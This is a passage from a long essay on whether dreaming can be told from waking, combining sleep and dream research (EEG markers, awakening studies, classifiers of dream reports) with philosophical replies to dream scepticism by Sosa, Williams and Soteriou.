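That step works much like Descartes's coherence test, but applied to a memory instead of a present scene. It can identify a dream of riding a broomstick, but not a dream of sweeping the terrace. In the diary study and the 2006 survey, the doubtful cases were mostly ordinary events. The students in the survey had tried several ways to resolve their doubts, and only outside information, such as asking a person who appeared in the memory, was associated with success. Those who had thought and talked about the event a lot were more likely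 to have come to believe it was real.

Suggestion can make people more likely to confuse dreams with waking. In *When Dreams Become Reality* (1995), Mazzoni and Loftus had people study a list of words, then hinted falsely that certain words from their own dream reports had been on it. The next day the participants falsely recognised many of the dream words, sometimes as often as they recognised words that had been on the list, and many said that they remembered seeing them. According to Hamatschek, the rate was between 58% and 73%. Misremembering a word list is, however, a much smaller mistake than believing that a dreamt conversation took place.

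### "Just now, were you awake or asleep?"

People also misjudge whether they have been asleep. Schneider, Fehér and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal assessment of sleep-wake perception in insomnia disorder*, studied 30 people with insomnia and 30 healthy sleepers. A vibrating bracelet woke them as many as twelve times in a night, and in a recorded interview they were asked whether they had just been awake or asleep. The researchers used only the 559 awakenings that followed at least two minutes of NREM sleep and produced a valid answer.

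The healthy sleepers said they had been awake after 49.4% of these awakenings, on average, and the people with insomnia after 59.4%. The study was too small to show whether the groups really differ. Both groups were very sure of their answers, whether they said they had been awake or asleep. In earlier studies, healthy people said they had been awake after 38% to 56% of awakenings from NREM sleep and 21% to 26% of awakenings from REM sleep.

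These numbers may be somewhat too high, because the researchers had to discard 225 awakenings in which the sleeper didn't respond to the bracelet, and some of those people were presumably very soundly asleep. The study also could not measure the corresponding hit rate, because it excluded awakenings from periods when the recording showed that the person had been awake.

Francesca Siclari's group in Lausanne studied much the same question with 256 electrodes on the scalp. *Feeling Awake during Sleep* (Lecci, Cataldi and colleagues, 2019) compared nine good sleepers with nine people who had paradoxical insomnia, a condition in which people feel that they barely sleep although recordings show that they do. These patients greatly underestimated how long they had slept. Schneider and colleagues' patients, on average, estimated their sleep almost exactly, while the healthy group overestimated theirs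 by about 9%. So healthy sleepers may say "awake" half the time when woken and still believe in the morning that they slept all night.

Sleepers who say they were awake may be partly right. The sleep stage didn't predict their answer, but fast brain activity in the two minutes before they woke did. Parts of the brain may have been in a wake-like state that scorers miss because they judge the recording as a whole.

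These judgements are about sleeping, not dreaming. Suppose an experimenter wakes a woman from N2 sleep and she says she was lying awake, thinking about work. She was lying in bed and thinking about work, so her only mistake was believing she was awake. If she had dreamt that she was at the office, she would have been wrong about where she was, which is the mistake that worries the sceptic. The 49.4% therefore doesn't belong in the dreaming row of the table.

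Dreams that cause more of one kind of error may cause less of the other. *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure* reports that people felt they had been sleeping more deeply when they had been having immersive dreams. Such dreams mislead people most about their surroundings while they last, but afterwards they seem to help people recognise that they were asleep.

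### Between waking and sleep

Some experiences fit neither row of the table well. Short dreams are common in N1 sleep and can occur while a person still feels awake. One student with excessive sleepiness, struggling to stay awake in class, looked down and saw the desk floating on an island in the ocean. About 80% of people with type 1 narcolepsy, the form that usually involves cataplexy, have hallucinations on falling asleep or waking up, according to *Narcolepsy and rapid eye movement sleep*. Most patients recognise them as unreal, but some find them so convincing that doctors mistake the condition for psychosis.

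In sleep paralysis, people feel awake but cannot move, and often sense or see an intruder. About 8% of the general population experience it, though estimates range from 2% to 60%. Mainieri and colleagues recorded five episodes, all in REM sleep, and one participant marked two of them with eye signals. *To be or not to be hallucinating* concludes that a sense of being awake doesn't show that one is awake. Other researchers describe sleep paralysis as waking consciousness combined with the slack muscles of REM sleep. On either description, a person may perceive the bedroom correctly while hallucinating the intruder.

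Some people also have out-of-body experiences, in which they seem to leave their body or see it from outside. In *Sleep paralysis in Italy*, 11 of 67 people reported having one during sleep paralysis. One woman seemed to watch from above as a tiger ate her body. Four others, who knew one another, said that after waking they found bites or bruises from an attack by the *Pandafeche*, a creature of Italian folklore.

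Campillo-Ferrer and colleagues published a new attempt to record such experiences in 2026. Starr (2026) reports in *Scientists Find Out-of-Body Experiences May Occur Between Sleep And Waking* that they recruited 35 people with experience of lucid dreaming or meditation. The participants meditated and drifted off to sleep while lights flashed, and moved their eyes left and right twice whenever something unusual happened to their sense of their body. Twenty of them reported 36 such experiences, including ten of being outside or above the body. The experiences happened most often during meditation, but some happened in REM or NREM sleep or when participants briefly roused from sleep.

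Slow brain waves were weaker during these experiences than in the participants' usual sleep or meditation, and fast ones were stronger. The slow activity was between the levels typical of sleep and waking, while the fast activity looked more like waking. The researchers suggest that the boundary between sleep and waking becomes blurred, whether the person is asleep or awake. Some of the fast activity may have come from eye muscles, as in the early studies of lucid dreams, because these participants were also signalling with their eyes. The study can't show how common the experiences are, because the researchers chose volunteers for their talents and used methods meant to provoke the experiences.

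### Why an image can seem real

Seeing an apple and imagining one activate much the same visual areas of the brain. The leading account of how people tell the two apart is that an image seems real when the signal in those areas crosses a threshold, whatever caused it. Perception usually produces a stronger signal than imagination, so this rule works most of the time.

In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023), Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming of University College London tested whether people who are awake confuse imagined images with real ones. Participants soon learn that real images are sometimes present and adjust their answers, so the researchers gave each person only one critical trial. They found that imagined and perceived signals add together, and that people judge the mixture to be real if it is strong enough.

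In 2025 they and two colleagues repeated the test in a brain scanner. According to Tombs's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality, And When It Fails*, 26 people looked for a faint pattern in visual noise while imagining either the same pattern or a different one. The pattern was present half the time. When people vividly imagined the same pattern, they were more likely to say that they saw it, even when the screen showed only noise. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain that is active in both seeing and imagining, rose and fell with these judgements, including the mistaken ones. Activity in frontal areas differed, and corresponded to the yes-or-no answer.

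People don't seem to notice when they make this mistake. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, found that imagining a pattern made participants more likely to report seeing it and more confident in their answers.

The account may explain why dreams feel real. In REM sleep the visual areas are highly active and little input from the eyes competes with them, so dreamt images could easily cross the threshold. Dreamers also don't feel that they are producing the images, so they lack another clue that the images are imagined. But Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, argue that neither clue is decisive even in waking life. Images sometimes come to mind unbidden, and people deliberately control part of what they perceive when they pay attention to it. They suggest that people weigh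 several such clues together, though researchers don't yet know how.

Applying this to dreams takes two further steps. The first is to assume that the same signal is at work when a sleeper sees a whole street, which is a reasonable guess, but the experiments tested waking people on a single faint pattern. The second, harder step is to go from judging that an image is real to judging that one is awake. These judgements differ, since a lucid dreamer may see the street as vividly as ever and know that it isn't there. The threshold could explain why the street looks real to both lucid and non-lucid dreamers, but not why only some of them realise that they are dreaming.

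## Can an observer tell dreaming from waking by brain recordings or by reports?

A sleeper may believe she is awake, and someone woken a moment ago may be wrong about whether she was asleep. An observer in the laboratory doesn't have to take her word for it, because he can record her sleep. He can tell from the recordings whether she is asleep much more reliably than whether she is dreaming. Once she describes what went through her mind, he can also try to tell from her words whether it was a dream.

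### Telling sleep from waking

REM sleep looks much like waking on the EEG, so scorers also rely on eye movements and muscle tone. Software that uses all three signals now does about as well as people. For their 2025 database, Wong and colleagues ran an automatic scorer on 1,462 recordings from the last moments before an awakening. It agreed with the human scorers over 72% of the time, which is close to how often human scorers agree with one another. Some of the disagreements were about which stage of sleep a person was in, not whether the person was asleep.

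Researchers have also looked for a sign of REM sleep in the brain waves themselves. One candidate is the spectral slope. In an EEG signal, faster waves are generally weaker, and when strength is plotted against frequency on logarithmic scales, the points fall roughly along a descending line. The spectral slope is the steepness of that line. Lendner, Helfrich and colleagues (2020), in *An electrophysiological marker of arousal level in humans*, measured it between 30 and 45 cycles per second, where few regular rhythms distort the line.

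In 14 healthy people the slope averaged −1.87 while they rested with their eyes closed, −3.46 in N3 (deep) sleep and −4.73 in REM sleep. On this measure REM sleep was further from waking than deep sleep was, although REM sleep looks most like waking to a human scorer. Lendner and colleagues think the slope reflects the balance between excitatory and inhibitory brain cells. Computer simulations suggest that more inhibition makes the slope steeper, and in mice inhibitory cells are especially active in REM sleep.

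They then tested how well the slope could sort recordings of 18 people into waking and REM sleep. Sorting by the slope was 76% accurate, where guessing would be 50% accurate. Sorting by the strength of the slow waves, the usual sign of deep sleep, was 61.5% accurate. For telling waking from N3 sleep, the slow waves were more accurate than the slope, at 82% against 73%, but the difference could be due to chance.

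The slope gets about one recording in four wrong, which is too many for it to replace the eye and muscle signals. Some of those errors may be the human scorers' mistakes, since Lendner and colleagues used the scorers' judgements as the right answers and put the usual agreement between experts at about 80%. A more serious worry is that the slope might be measuring muscle activity, because the muscles of the head produce electrical activity in the same range of frequencies and go slack in REM sleep. When the researchers corrected for this, the link between slope and sleep stage became stronger. They also found the same pattern at 155 of 352 recording sites inside the brains of ten epilepsy patients, where muscles interfere much less.

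The slope also varies from person to person. In the epilepsy patients' scalp recordings it averaged −2.99 during waking, which is closer to the healthy group's value for N3 sleep than for rest. An observer would therefore do better to compare a sleeper's slope with her own waking baseline than with a fixed number. *Sources of Variation in the Spectral Slope of the Sleep EEG* confirms in a large sample that the slope is steepest in REM sleep and shows that it flattens with age, most of all in REM.

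Other researchers disturb the brain and record its response. They do this because, according to *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience*, similar activity may occur with and without consciousness, so simply recording it can miss the difference. They use transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head sends a brief magnetic pulse into the brain, and record the response with an EEG. The activity spreads to other regions when people are awake but stays where the pulse landed in NREM sleep, as *Assessing Consciousness through Neurofeedback and Neuromodulation* describes.

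The perturbational complexity index scores this response by how far a computer can compress it. A response that is the same everywhere compresses well and scores near 0, and a random one scores near 1. Waking people score in between. According to *Segregated brain state during hypnosis*, researchers generally take a value below 0.31 to indicate unconsciousness.

The index separates waking from NREM sleep, but it is meant to show whether a brain can support experience, not whether the person is awake. If it works as intended, someone in a vivid dream should score about as high as someone awake, so an observer couldn't use it to tell them apart. Doctors want to use it for patients with brain injuries who cannot answer questions. In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, 11 of 12 patients who showed slight signs of awareness scored above the cut-off. So did 4 of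 11 patients who showed none, but those four could not give reports to check the scores against.

### The back of the brain

Sleep stage is only a rough guide to whether someone is dreaming, so researchers have compared recordings from the same stage after which sleepers gave different reports.

Siclari, Baird and colleagues (2017), in *The neural correlates of dreaming*, recorded sleepers' brain activity with 256 electrodes on the scalp. They woke people with a sound and asked what they had been experiencing just before. People could describe an experience, report one whose content they had lost (a "white dream"), or say that they had experienced nothing. The researchers woke one group of 32 people 233 times in all, and a second group of seven, who had practised reporting their dreams for two weeks, 815 times in all.

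Siclari and colleagues found that slow waves (1 to 4 cycles per second) in an area at the back of the brain were weaker before people reported an experience than before they reported none. This area, which they call the posterior "hot zone", includes the visual areas and some neighbouring regions. They found the same difference in REM sleep, although only ten people gave both kinds of report in that stage. Slow waves plausibly matter because brain cells fire and fall silent together during them, which disrupts communication between parts of the brain.

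People who reported white dreams had weaker slow waves than people who reported no experience, and their slow waves did not differ reliably from those of people who could describe a dream. If the hot zone only helped people remember what they had dreamt, we would expect those who reported white dreams to resemble those who reported nothing.

Fast activity in particular areas also seemed to match what people dreamt about. It was stronger in a face-recognition area when a dream contained faces, and in a speech-comprehension area when someone in the dream was talking. These results come from only seven people and barely reached statistical significance, so they are much less secure than the finding about slow waves.

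Siclari and colleagues then tried to predict reports. They monitored seven new people in NREM sleep and woke them when activity in the hot zone crossed a threshold. They predicted a dream if slow waves were weak and fast activity was strong, and no experience if the reverse was true. After they discarded recordings with interference, 33 of 36 predictions of a dream and 21 of 26 predictions of no experience were right, or 87% overall. Predicting a dream every time would have been right in 61% of cases.

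This is the best result anyone has reported for the task, but the researchers woke people only when the signal was clearly high or clearly low. We can't infer from the result how often they would have been right at a random moment of the night, when the signal might be in between.

Siclari's group later found a similar pattern in people who sleepwalk or have related episodes. For *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams* (2024), Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues interviewed people immediately after such episodes. The back of the brain had been more active before episodes in which they remembered an experience than before those in which they reported none.

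### Dreaming or remembering a dream?

The strongest criticism came from the French sleep researcher Perrine Ruby, who argues in *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet* (2020) that Siclari and colleagues found brain activity associated with recalling a dream afterwards, not with having one. Someone who says she experienced nothing may have forgotten her dream. Ruby points out that something people come across during the day can remind them of a dream they couldn't recall in the morning. The recordings that Siclari and colleagues classed as dreamless may therefore include some dreams, and nobody knows how many.

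She adds that the hot zone includes a region involved in memory, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. People who often recall their dreams have more activity there than people who rarely do, both asleep and awake. People with damage to that region may stop reporting dreams altogether. She also says that 14 earlier studies using the same method had inconsistent results.

The white dreams partly answer her. The hot zone was active even though the sleepers could not recall what they had dreamt. But they still had to remember that they had dreamt. Someone who had forgotten even that would give the same answer as someone who had never dreamt, so the study can't distinguish the two.

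### Guessing blind

Ruby also cited an experiment that had failed to find any difference, *The Dream Catcher experiment* by Wong, Noreika and colleagues (2020). It simplified the Dream Catcher test of the Finnish researcher Antti Revonsuo, who proposed that scientists would understand the brain basis of consciousness only when they could work out what a sleeper is dreaming from brain activity alone. In the 2020 experiment, the analysts only had to say whether the sleeper was dreaming.

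A team in Finland woke people from NREM sleep during the first hours of the night and collected their reports. From 294 awakenings they selected 54 one-minute recordings from nine people. Three of each person's recordings preceded a dream report and three preceded a report of no experience. The team removed the labels and sent the recordings to analysts in Australia, who had to sort them into the two kinds. After each attempt, the team in Finland told the analysts their score and gave them another piece of information.

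| What the analysts knew | Decisions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the recordings | 54 | 29 (54%) |
| Also which recordings made up a pair, one dreaming and one dreamless, from the same person | 27 | 16 (59%) |
| Also which six recordings came from each person | 27 | 16 (59%) |
| Also which three of each person's six belonged together | 9 | 4 (44%) |
| Also which 27 of all the recordings belonged together | 1 | 0 |

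None of these scores was reliably better than guessing. In the first attempt, the analysts' software grouped recordings by similarity. For 24 of the 27 pairs, it put both recordings in the same group, so it had mostly sorted them by whose brain they came from. By the last attempt, the analysts had two piles of 27 recordings and only had to say which was the dreaming pile. They calculated three measures from earlier research, two of them from Siclari and colleagues, and all three indicated the wrong pile.

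This result has often been contrasted with the 87%, but the two tasks were very different. The analysts had no labelled examples to learn from, while Siclari and colleagues had already studied over a thousand awakenings. The Finnish recordings also used far fewer electrodes, which makes it harder to isolate activity at the back of the brain. With nine people, the experiment could reliably have detected only a very large difference. The Finnish team had deliberately chosen simple, static dreams, such as a single motionless scene, which may differ less from no experience than a long and eventful dream would.

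Wong and colleagues also suggest that the weak slow waves earlier studies linked to dreaming might indicate only that a person was sleeping lightly. Slow waves define deep sleep, and sleepers report fewer dreams the deeper they sleep. On this view, Siclari and colleagues succeeded because they woke people from light sleep when they predicted a dream and from deep sleep when they predicted none. When the team in Finland matched the two kinds of recording for sleep stage, the difference disappeared.

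That is a reasonable suspicion, but matching recordings for sleep depth may also remove the difference researchers are looking for. If slow waves prevent experience, then people dream less in deep sleep because of the slow waves, and two sets of recordings with equally strong slow waves shouldn't differ much. Sleep depth also explains the NREM results better than the REM result, since depth is less of an issue in REM sleep, though the REM result depends on ten people. Settling the matter would take many recordings in which the slow waves at the back of the brain differ while those elsewhere are the same.

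### Thousands of awakenings

Most studies of this kind are too small to settle much. The database that Wong and colleagues described in 2025 is far larger, with 2,643 awakenings of 505 people from 20 datasets. To test whether the EEG could predict a report, they used the last 30 seconds before each awakening in six of the datasets, recorded from only three electrodes. In NREM sleep, 456 recordings were followed by a report of an experience and 252 by a report of none. In REM sleep, the numbers were 282 and 51.

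Simple accuracy would be misleading here, because a program that always answered "dreaming" for REM sleep would be right 85% of the time without looking at the recordings. Wong and colleagues therefore report the area under the curve. This is the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen recording that preceded a dream report as more dream-like than a randomly chosen recording that preceded a report of no experience. A score of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 is perfect.

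The best programs scored 0.586 in NREM sleep and 0.700 in REM sleep. Both scores were higher than the same programs got on shuffled labels, so the EEG contains some information about whether people will report an experience. But in NREM sleep the programs rank the pair correctly only about 59 times in 100, which is far too unreliable to show whether a particular sleeper is dreaming.

The larger study's score suggests that the Dream Catcher experiment may have failed because it was too small. In the experiment's second and third attempts, analysts had to say which of two recordings preceded a dream, and they were right 59% of the time. The larger study found almost the same rate, although the two recordings in its pairs could come from different people. The Dream Catcher attempts had only 27 pairs, too few to distinguish a real 59% from luck. A study would need about 250 pairs to have a good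 chance of doing so.

In NREM sleep, the automatic scorer also rated recordings that preceded an experience as somewhat more like waking than recordings that did not. Wong and colleagues wonder whether some NREM dreams come from a kind of hidden waking. The result is consistent with both the hot-zone findings and the suspicion about light sleep, so it doesn't favour either. In his review of awakening studies, Stucky reports that researchers still don't agree on which brain activity accompanies dreaming.

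### Sorting written reports

An observer without a brain recording may still be able to judge from a written description. In the diary study described earlier, outsiders correctly sorted about 84% of written entries into dreams and real events. Computers can do better, at least with some texts.

Hendrickx, Onrust and colleagues (2016), in *Unraveling reported dreams with text analytics*, compared about 21,600 English dream reports from DreamBank, an online archive, with personal stories of roughly the same total length from the discussion site Reddit and the online diary site Prosebox. They removed telltale words such as "dream" and "woke", and never tested a program on an author whose texts it had learned from. Three programs each correctly sorted about 97% of the 39,480 texts into dream reports and personal stories.

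The words that counted most were these:

| Pointed to a dream report | Pointed to a story from waking life |
|---|---|
| setting, building, room, riding, swimming | 2014, today, tonight, yesterday, months |
| somebody, somewhere | please, thanks |
| remember, recall | a smiley, a question mark |

Some of these words probably reflect what dreams are like. Dreamers find themselves in a place, often with people they can't identify, and seldom know the date. Other words reflect why and where people wrote the text. Someone asked to write down a dream will use "remember" and "recall", and someone posting on Reddit will thank the readers or ask them a question. A program could classify many texts correctly by recognising whether they came from an archive or a website, so the 97% overstates how well it can tell a dream from a waking experience.

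A fairer comparison would use the same people speaking in the same circumstances. *Graph analysis of dream reports is especially informative about psychosis* comes closer to this. The researchers turned each spoken report into a network, with a point for every word and a line from each word to the next, ignoring what the words meant. A program could tell dream reports from waking reports by the shape of their networks, with a score of 0.807 for healthy people and 0.753 for people with bipolar disorder, on the same scale as the scores above. When the researchers analysed stretches of 30 words, the score for healthy people fell to 0.65, so the program may have relied partly on the length of the reports. In people with schizophrenia, dream and waking reports had the same structure.

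Elce, Bontempi and colleagues made the most careful comparison of dream and waking reports in *Individual traits and experiences predict the content of dreams* (2026). For two weeks, 207 Italian adults recorded every morning what had been going through their minds before they woke. Once a day, at an unpredictable time, a text message also prompted them to record what they had just been experiencing. The researchers deleted openings such as "tonight I dreamt" and comments like "that doesn't make any sense". They had three AI language models rate 1,687 dream reports and 1,679 waking reports on 16 features. The ratings agreed well with those of trained people.

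Dream reports were much more bizarre than waking reports and contained more sights, places and other people. Waking reports contained more thoughts and references to time, and their narrators had more control over what they did. The contrast between places in dreams and dates in waking life therefore appears here too, where websites are not a factor.

Elce and colleagues didn't try to sort individual reports, but one can estimate how well bizarreness alone would do it. The average bizarreness ratings of dream and waking reports were 1.88 standard deviations apart. If the ratings followed bell curves, a randomly chosen dream report would be more bizarre than a randomly chosen waking report about nine times in ten. The remaining cases would include dreams of ordinary mornings, which matter most to someone trying to tell dreams from waking life.

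These results concern descriptions that people gave while awake, usually knowing whether they were describing a dream. The researchers relied on the speakers and writers to say which descriptions were of dreams. If somebody had mistaken a dream for a real event and posted it on Reddit, it would have counted as a waking story, and a program that recognised it as a dream would have been marked wrong.

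### What the measures are checked against

The same difficulty affects brain recordings. Researchers can check a measure of sleep against the sleeper's eyes, muscles and failure to respond, but they can check a measure of dreaming only against what people say on waking. Windt raised this objection to the imagined film of a dream.

Judging measures of dreaming by sleepers' reports can lead researchers to prefer the wrong measure. Suppose they wake people 100 times, and the sleepers were dreaming 70 times but have completely forgotten 10 of those dreams. The researchers will hear 60 reports of a dream and 40 of no experience. A perfect detector of dreaming would register a dream 70 times, so it would conflict with 10 of the reports, and the researchers would conclude that it was 90% accurate. A detector that picked up only the dreams that would be remembered would register 60 and seem perfect.

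Siclari and colleagues could reduce but not eliminate the risk of mistaking a forgotten dream for unconsciousness. They interviewed people straight after waking them and asked about dreams whose content they couldn't remember. Wong and colleagues concede that as long as researchers rely on recollection, no test can show whether a person who reports nothing was unconscious or has forgotten the experience.

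Lucid dreamers are a partial exception, since they can signal that they are dreaming before they have had time to forget it. Researchers could in principle use these signals to check a detector without waking anyone. But to find out whether the detector ever gives false positives, they also need sleepers who are certainly not dreaming, and a person who is experiencing nothing cannot signal that.

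## If dreamers are deceived, can a person who is awake still know it?

Dreamers almost always take themselves to be awake. An observer watching the recordings knows better, but somebody who wonders at breakfast whether they are awake can't settle the matter by asking the observer, because they might be dreaming the observer too. They have to rely on what they can tell for themselves, and the sceptic argues that they can't tell:

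1. While people are dreaming, they can't tell that they are dreaming.
2. If people can't tell that they are dreaming when they are, they can't tell that they are awake when they are.
3. So people who are awake can't tell that they are awake.

The first line is true of most dreams, though not of lucid ones. Several philosophers accept it for ordinary dreams and attack the second.

### Why a true judgement might not be knowledge

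People who are awake are always right when they judge "I am awake", but dreamers judge or assume the same thing almost as often. The judgement therefore doesn't seem to depend much on whether the person is awake.

In *Replies to My Critics*, Ernest Sosa (2010) compares two ways philosophers define tracking. A belief is *sensitive* if the person would not have held it if it had been false. A belief is *safe* if the person could not easily have held it on the same basis while it was false.

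Sosa answers most sceptical stories by requiring beliefs to be safe rather than sensitive. Sceptics can always invent a story that makes a belief insensitive. A brain in a vat that scientists fed ordinary experiences would still believe it was not a brain in a vat, so nobody's belief that they aren't one is sensitive. But the belief is safe, because nobody is at any real risk of ending up in a vat.

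Dreaming is harder to dismiss because people do it every night. If dreamers form the same beliefs as waking people, on the basis of the same kind of experience, then the belief "I am awake" is neither sensitive nor safe. Sosa compares the danger to a minefield, which threatens the people crossing it whether or not they have any reason to suspect it. A sceptic who argues this way needs to show only that people could easily have been wrong, and doesn't have to demand certainty as Descartes did.

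### Williams and the drunk

In 1953 the philosopher Margaret Macdonald argued that no mark could show people that they are awake, since they could always dream that the mark was there. Malcolm took up the argument, and Bernard Williams answered it in an appendix to his 1978 book on Descartes. *Dreams, agency, and judgement* (Soteriou, 2017) examines Williams's answer closely.

Williams answers that people may lack an ability in one state and have it in another. Drunkenness is the easiest example. In Leite's (2009) version, from *Austin, Dreams, and Skepticism*, a drunk man slurs his speech but is convinced that he is speaking clearly. When he is sober, he can hear that his speech is clear. It would be absurd to tell him that he can't know he is sober now because he wouldn't know he was drunk if he were.

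Williams lists the reasons why people might be unable to recognise the state they are in, from the most drastic to the least:

| Why the person can't tell | Example |
|---|---|
| They don't exist | Death |
| They are conscious of nothing | Dreamless sleep |
| They can't reach any conclusion, or any rational one | Some drugged states, severe drunkenness, lack of oxygen |
| They reason well, but their experience misleads them | A good forgery |

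He thought Descartes had put dreaming in the last row. If that is right, the sceptic has a strong case, because a person who reasons equally well in both states, from experiences that may be just alike, has no basis for telling them apart. Williams found this absurd and put dreaming in the third row. In his view, dreamers can have false beliefs, as drunks can, but they can't rationally work anything out. So if a way of telling that one is awake fails in dreams, that is no objection to it, because no way of telling anything works there.

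According to Williams, people who are awake can notice that their experience is coherent. They can also explain dreaming as something that happens to sleepers, whereas dreams offer no comparable explanation of waking.

Williams is right that the second line of the sceptic's argument is false as a general rule, but his examples don't show that waking people can tell they are awake. Suppose a drunk man and a sober man leave a party, each judging that he is fit to drive because he feels fine. The sober man is right, but he doesn't know it if he has only the feeling to go on, because drunks feel fine too. He does know it if he remembers drinking nothing but water. The comparison with drunkenness therefore helps only if people who are awake have something better to go on than the dreamer's sense of being awake. Williams thinks they do, but the sceptic will want evidence.

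The claim that dreamers can't reason is empirical, and as a claim about all dreams it is false. Lucid dreamers reason correctly about their own state. The man in the German laboratory wasn't lucid, yet he correctly solved "5 minus 2" while failing to realise from the beeping lamp that he was dreaming. He seems to belong partly in the third row and partly in the last.

A defender of Williams could make the narrower claim that most dreamers reason badly about whether they are awake. That is probably true, but it doesn't fully support his argument. Williams could dismiss dreamt uses of a test because he thought no reasoning takes place in dreams at all. If some dreamers reason competently and still conclude that they are awake, their mistakes count against the test.

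### Sosa on what dreamers believe

Sosa agrees with Williams that people who are awake can know it even though dreamers can't tell they are dreaming. But he thinks Williams conceded too much by allowing that dreamers have beliefs, because in his view dreaming is imagining.

In *Sueños y filosofía*, Sosa (2005) distinguishes what happens *in* a dream from what happens *while* somebody dreams. If a lion chases a woman in her dream, no lion is chasing her while she dreams. If it rains while she dreams, it need not rain in her dream. Sosa applies the same distinction to her mental states. In her dream she believes a lion is chasing her and decides to run, but while she dreams she imagines believing and deciding these things.

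One of his arguments is that people keep their beliefs overnight. The woman went to bed knowing that she would lie there until morning and where she had left her shoes. She presumably still knows this while asleep, and it is hard to see how she could also believe that she is running from a lion. He also argues that drunks are less responsible than sober people for what they decide, but nobody is responsible at all for a crime they decide on in a dream, which suggests that they never decided on it. Soteriou doubts this argument because people who were drugged through no fault of their own may bear no responsibility either.

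If Sosa is right, the danger that made the dream doubt special disappears. People couldn't easily have believed falsely, in a dream, that they were sitting by a fire, because dreamers don't have such beliefs. He also concludes that "I am awake" is as secure as Descartes's "I think", because anyone who really makes the judgement is awake and so can't make it falsely. As Hamdo (2025) quotes him in *Imagination and belief in dreams*, people can affirm "I think, therefore I am awake" just as well as "I think, therefore I am".

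Jonathan Ichikawa, who also holds that dreaming is a kind of imagining, objected in 2008 that it would be irresponsible to believe on these grounds that one is awake. Sosa may have shown that a woman who really judges that she is awake must be right. But she still needs to know that she is judging and not just imagining doing so, and in a dream she would confuse the two. On Ichikawa's view, the doubt survives, though the threat is no longer that she believes something false.

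Sosa notices that his own theory deepens the doubt. Descartes thought he could be sure that he seemed to see light even if there was no fire. But if dreamers only imagine their thoughts and experiences, people can wonder whether they even *think* they see a fire.

Soteriou adds that "I am awake" could be as secure as "I think" only if people knew, just by thinking about it, that Sosa's theory of dreams is correct. The theory may be true, but it isn't obvious. Hamdo argues that the doubt persists because of how dreams feel: a dream can be as compelling as a belief even if the dreamer forms no belief. Peláez Cedrés (2024) uses cases in which people simulate a state of mind to argue that people lack the immediate access to their own beliefs that would protect them from such confusion.

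### Is the imagination theory true?

Philosophers who defend Sosa's theory of dreams have found new arguments for it. *Content determination in dreams supports the imagination theory* (Gregory 2024) gives the example of a philosopher who dreams of being an accountant on holiday at a tropical resort. Nothing about the beach suggests that he is an accountant. If he really came to believe that he was one, something would have to change his mind back before he woke up, and this would have to happen every time anyone had such a dream. If he only imagined it, he never stopped believing that he was a philosopher, so his mind would not need to be changed back.

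This is a good argument that dreams involve imagining. But Sosa's answer to the sceptic requires that dreams never involve beliefs, and Gregory doesn't claim that. A few false beliefs in dreams about being awake would be enough to show that "I am awake" isn't like "I think", which nobody can judge falsely.

The Stanford recordings may contain such a case. One of LaBerge's sleepers signalled "I am dreaming" and then, in a false awakening, "I am awake". The sleeper made real eye movements, following a real agreement. Sosa could say that the sleeper only imagined being awake and acted on what they imagined, as a child playing shop really hands over pebbles. But if the first signal expressed a real judgement, it would be odd to say that the second, from the same person a minute and a half later, did not. To be consistent, Sosa would have to deny that the sleeper ever judged that they were dreaming,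 which would make it hard to explain why they signalled when they did.

*Imagining a Way Out of Dream Skepticism* (2023) bases another reply on the sensory side of the theory, the idea that dream scenes are mental images like those in daydreams. It adds the premise that nobody can have two separate images in the same sense at once. If both premises are right, a woman who can picture an elephant while still seeing her kitchen has reason to think that the kitchen isn't a mental image. Both are claims about how the mind works, and evidence could count against them. A dreamer might also wrongly think she had done this, which is Hobbes's objection to Descartes.

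### Knowing something and knowing that one knows it

Sosa has a second answer that depends less on his theory of dreams. He says people have *animal knowledge* when their belief is true because they used a reliable ability, such as eyesight, in good conditions. They have *reflective knowledge* when they also understand, in the same reliable way, that this is how they got it right. A person who sees a fire in normal conditions has animal knowledge of the fire, even if they could easily have been asleep. Sosa says that a belief can be true because of an ability even if that ability is fragile, so animal knowledge doesn't have to be safe.

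Sosa's own example shows that this may offer little to the person who is worried. Someone looks at a red surface, unaware that a joker controls both the surface and the lamp and could just as easily have shone red light on a white surface. The light happens to be white, so the viewer sees the true colour and has animal knowledge that the surface is red. But they would have been just as confident if the surface had been white under red light, so Sosa denies that they know that they know.

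Two critics, Miguel Ángel Fernández and Jonathan Kvanvig, questioned Sosa's treatment of such cases. Fernández asked why a person who might easily have been dreaming is any better off than the viewer. Sosa replied that this worry had troubled him throughout the book they were discussing. The question is hard for him because a person with the Now Dreaming Doubt is asking for reflective knowledge. They already suspect that they know there is a fire in front of them *if* they are awake, so telling them this does not resolve their doubt.

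### What waking people can do with their minds

Soteriou tries to repair Sosa's theory by asking what people lose when they sleep. He allows that dreamers have some beliefs about the contents of their dreams, because without any beliefs they wouldn't know what they were dreaming, and dreaming would be no more deceptive than dreamless sleep. He suggests that they lose control over their own thinking.

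He takes the idea from Brian O'Shaughnessy, who wrote that a person who is awake is "master in one's own mental house". Waking people still have unbidden thoughts, but they can direct their attention, weigh a question and decide it, so judging is an action. In a dream, according to this theory, people only imagine judging. Imagining an action isn't even a failed attempt at it, just as someone who imagines lifting a piano hasn't tried to lift it.

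People usually know what they are doing because they are the ones doing it. A woman adding up a bill doesn't have to observe herself to find out that she is adding. Soteriou proposes that people know in the same way whether they are judging or merely imagining. On this view, when sleep removes people's control over their thinking, it removes this knowledge as well, so dreamers can't notice that anything is missing.

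A sceptic can use this to suggest that the reader's mind may be paralysed right now and only seem to be in control of its thoughts. Soteriou answers that people can take this suggestion seriously only by stepping back from their beliefs and suspending judgement, which requires the control they are supposed to doubt. Descartes relied on the same freedom when he decided to withhold assent from everything doubtful.

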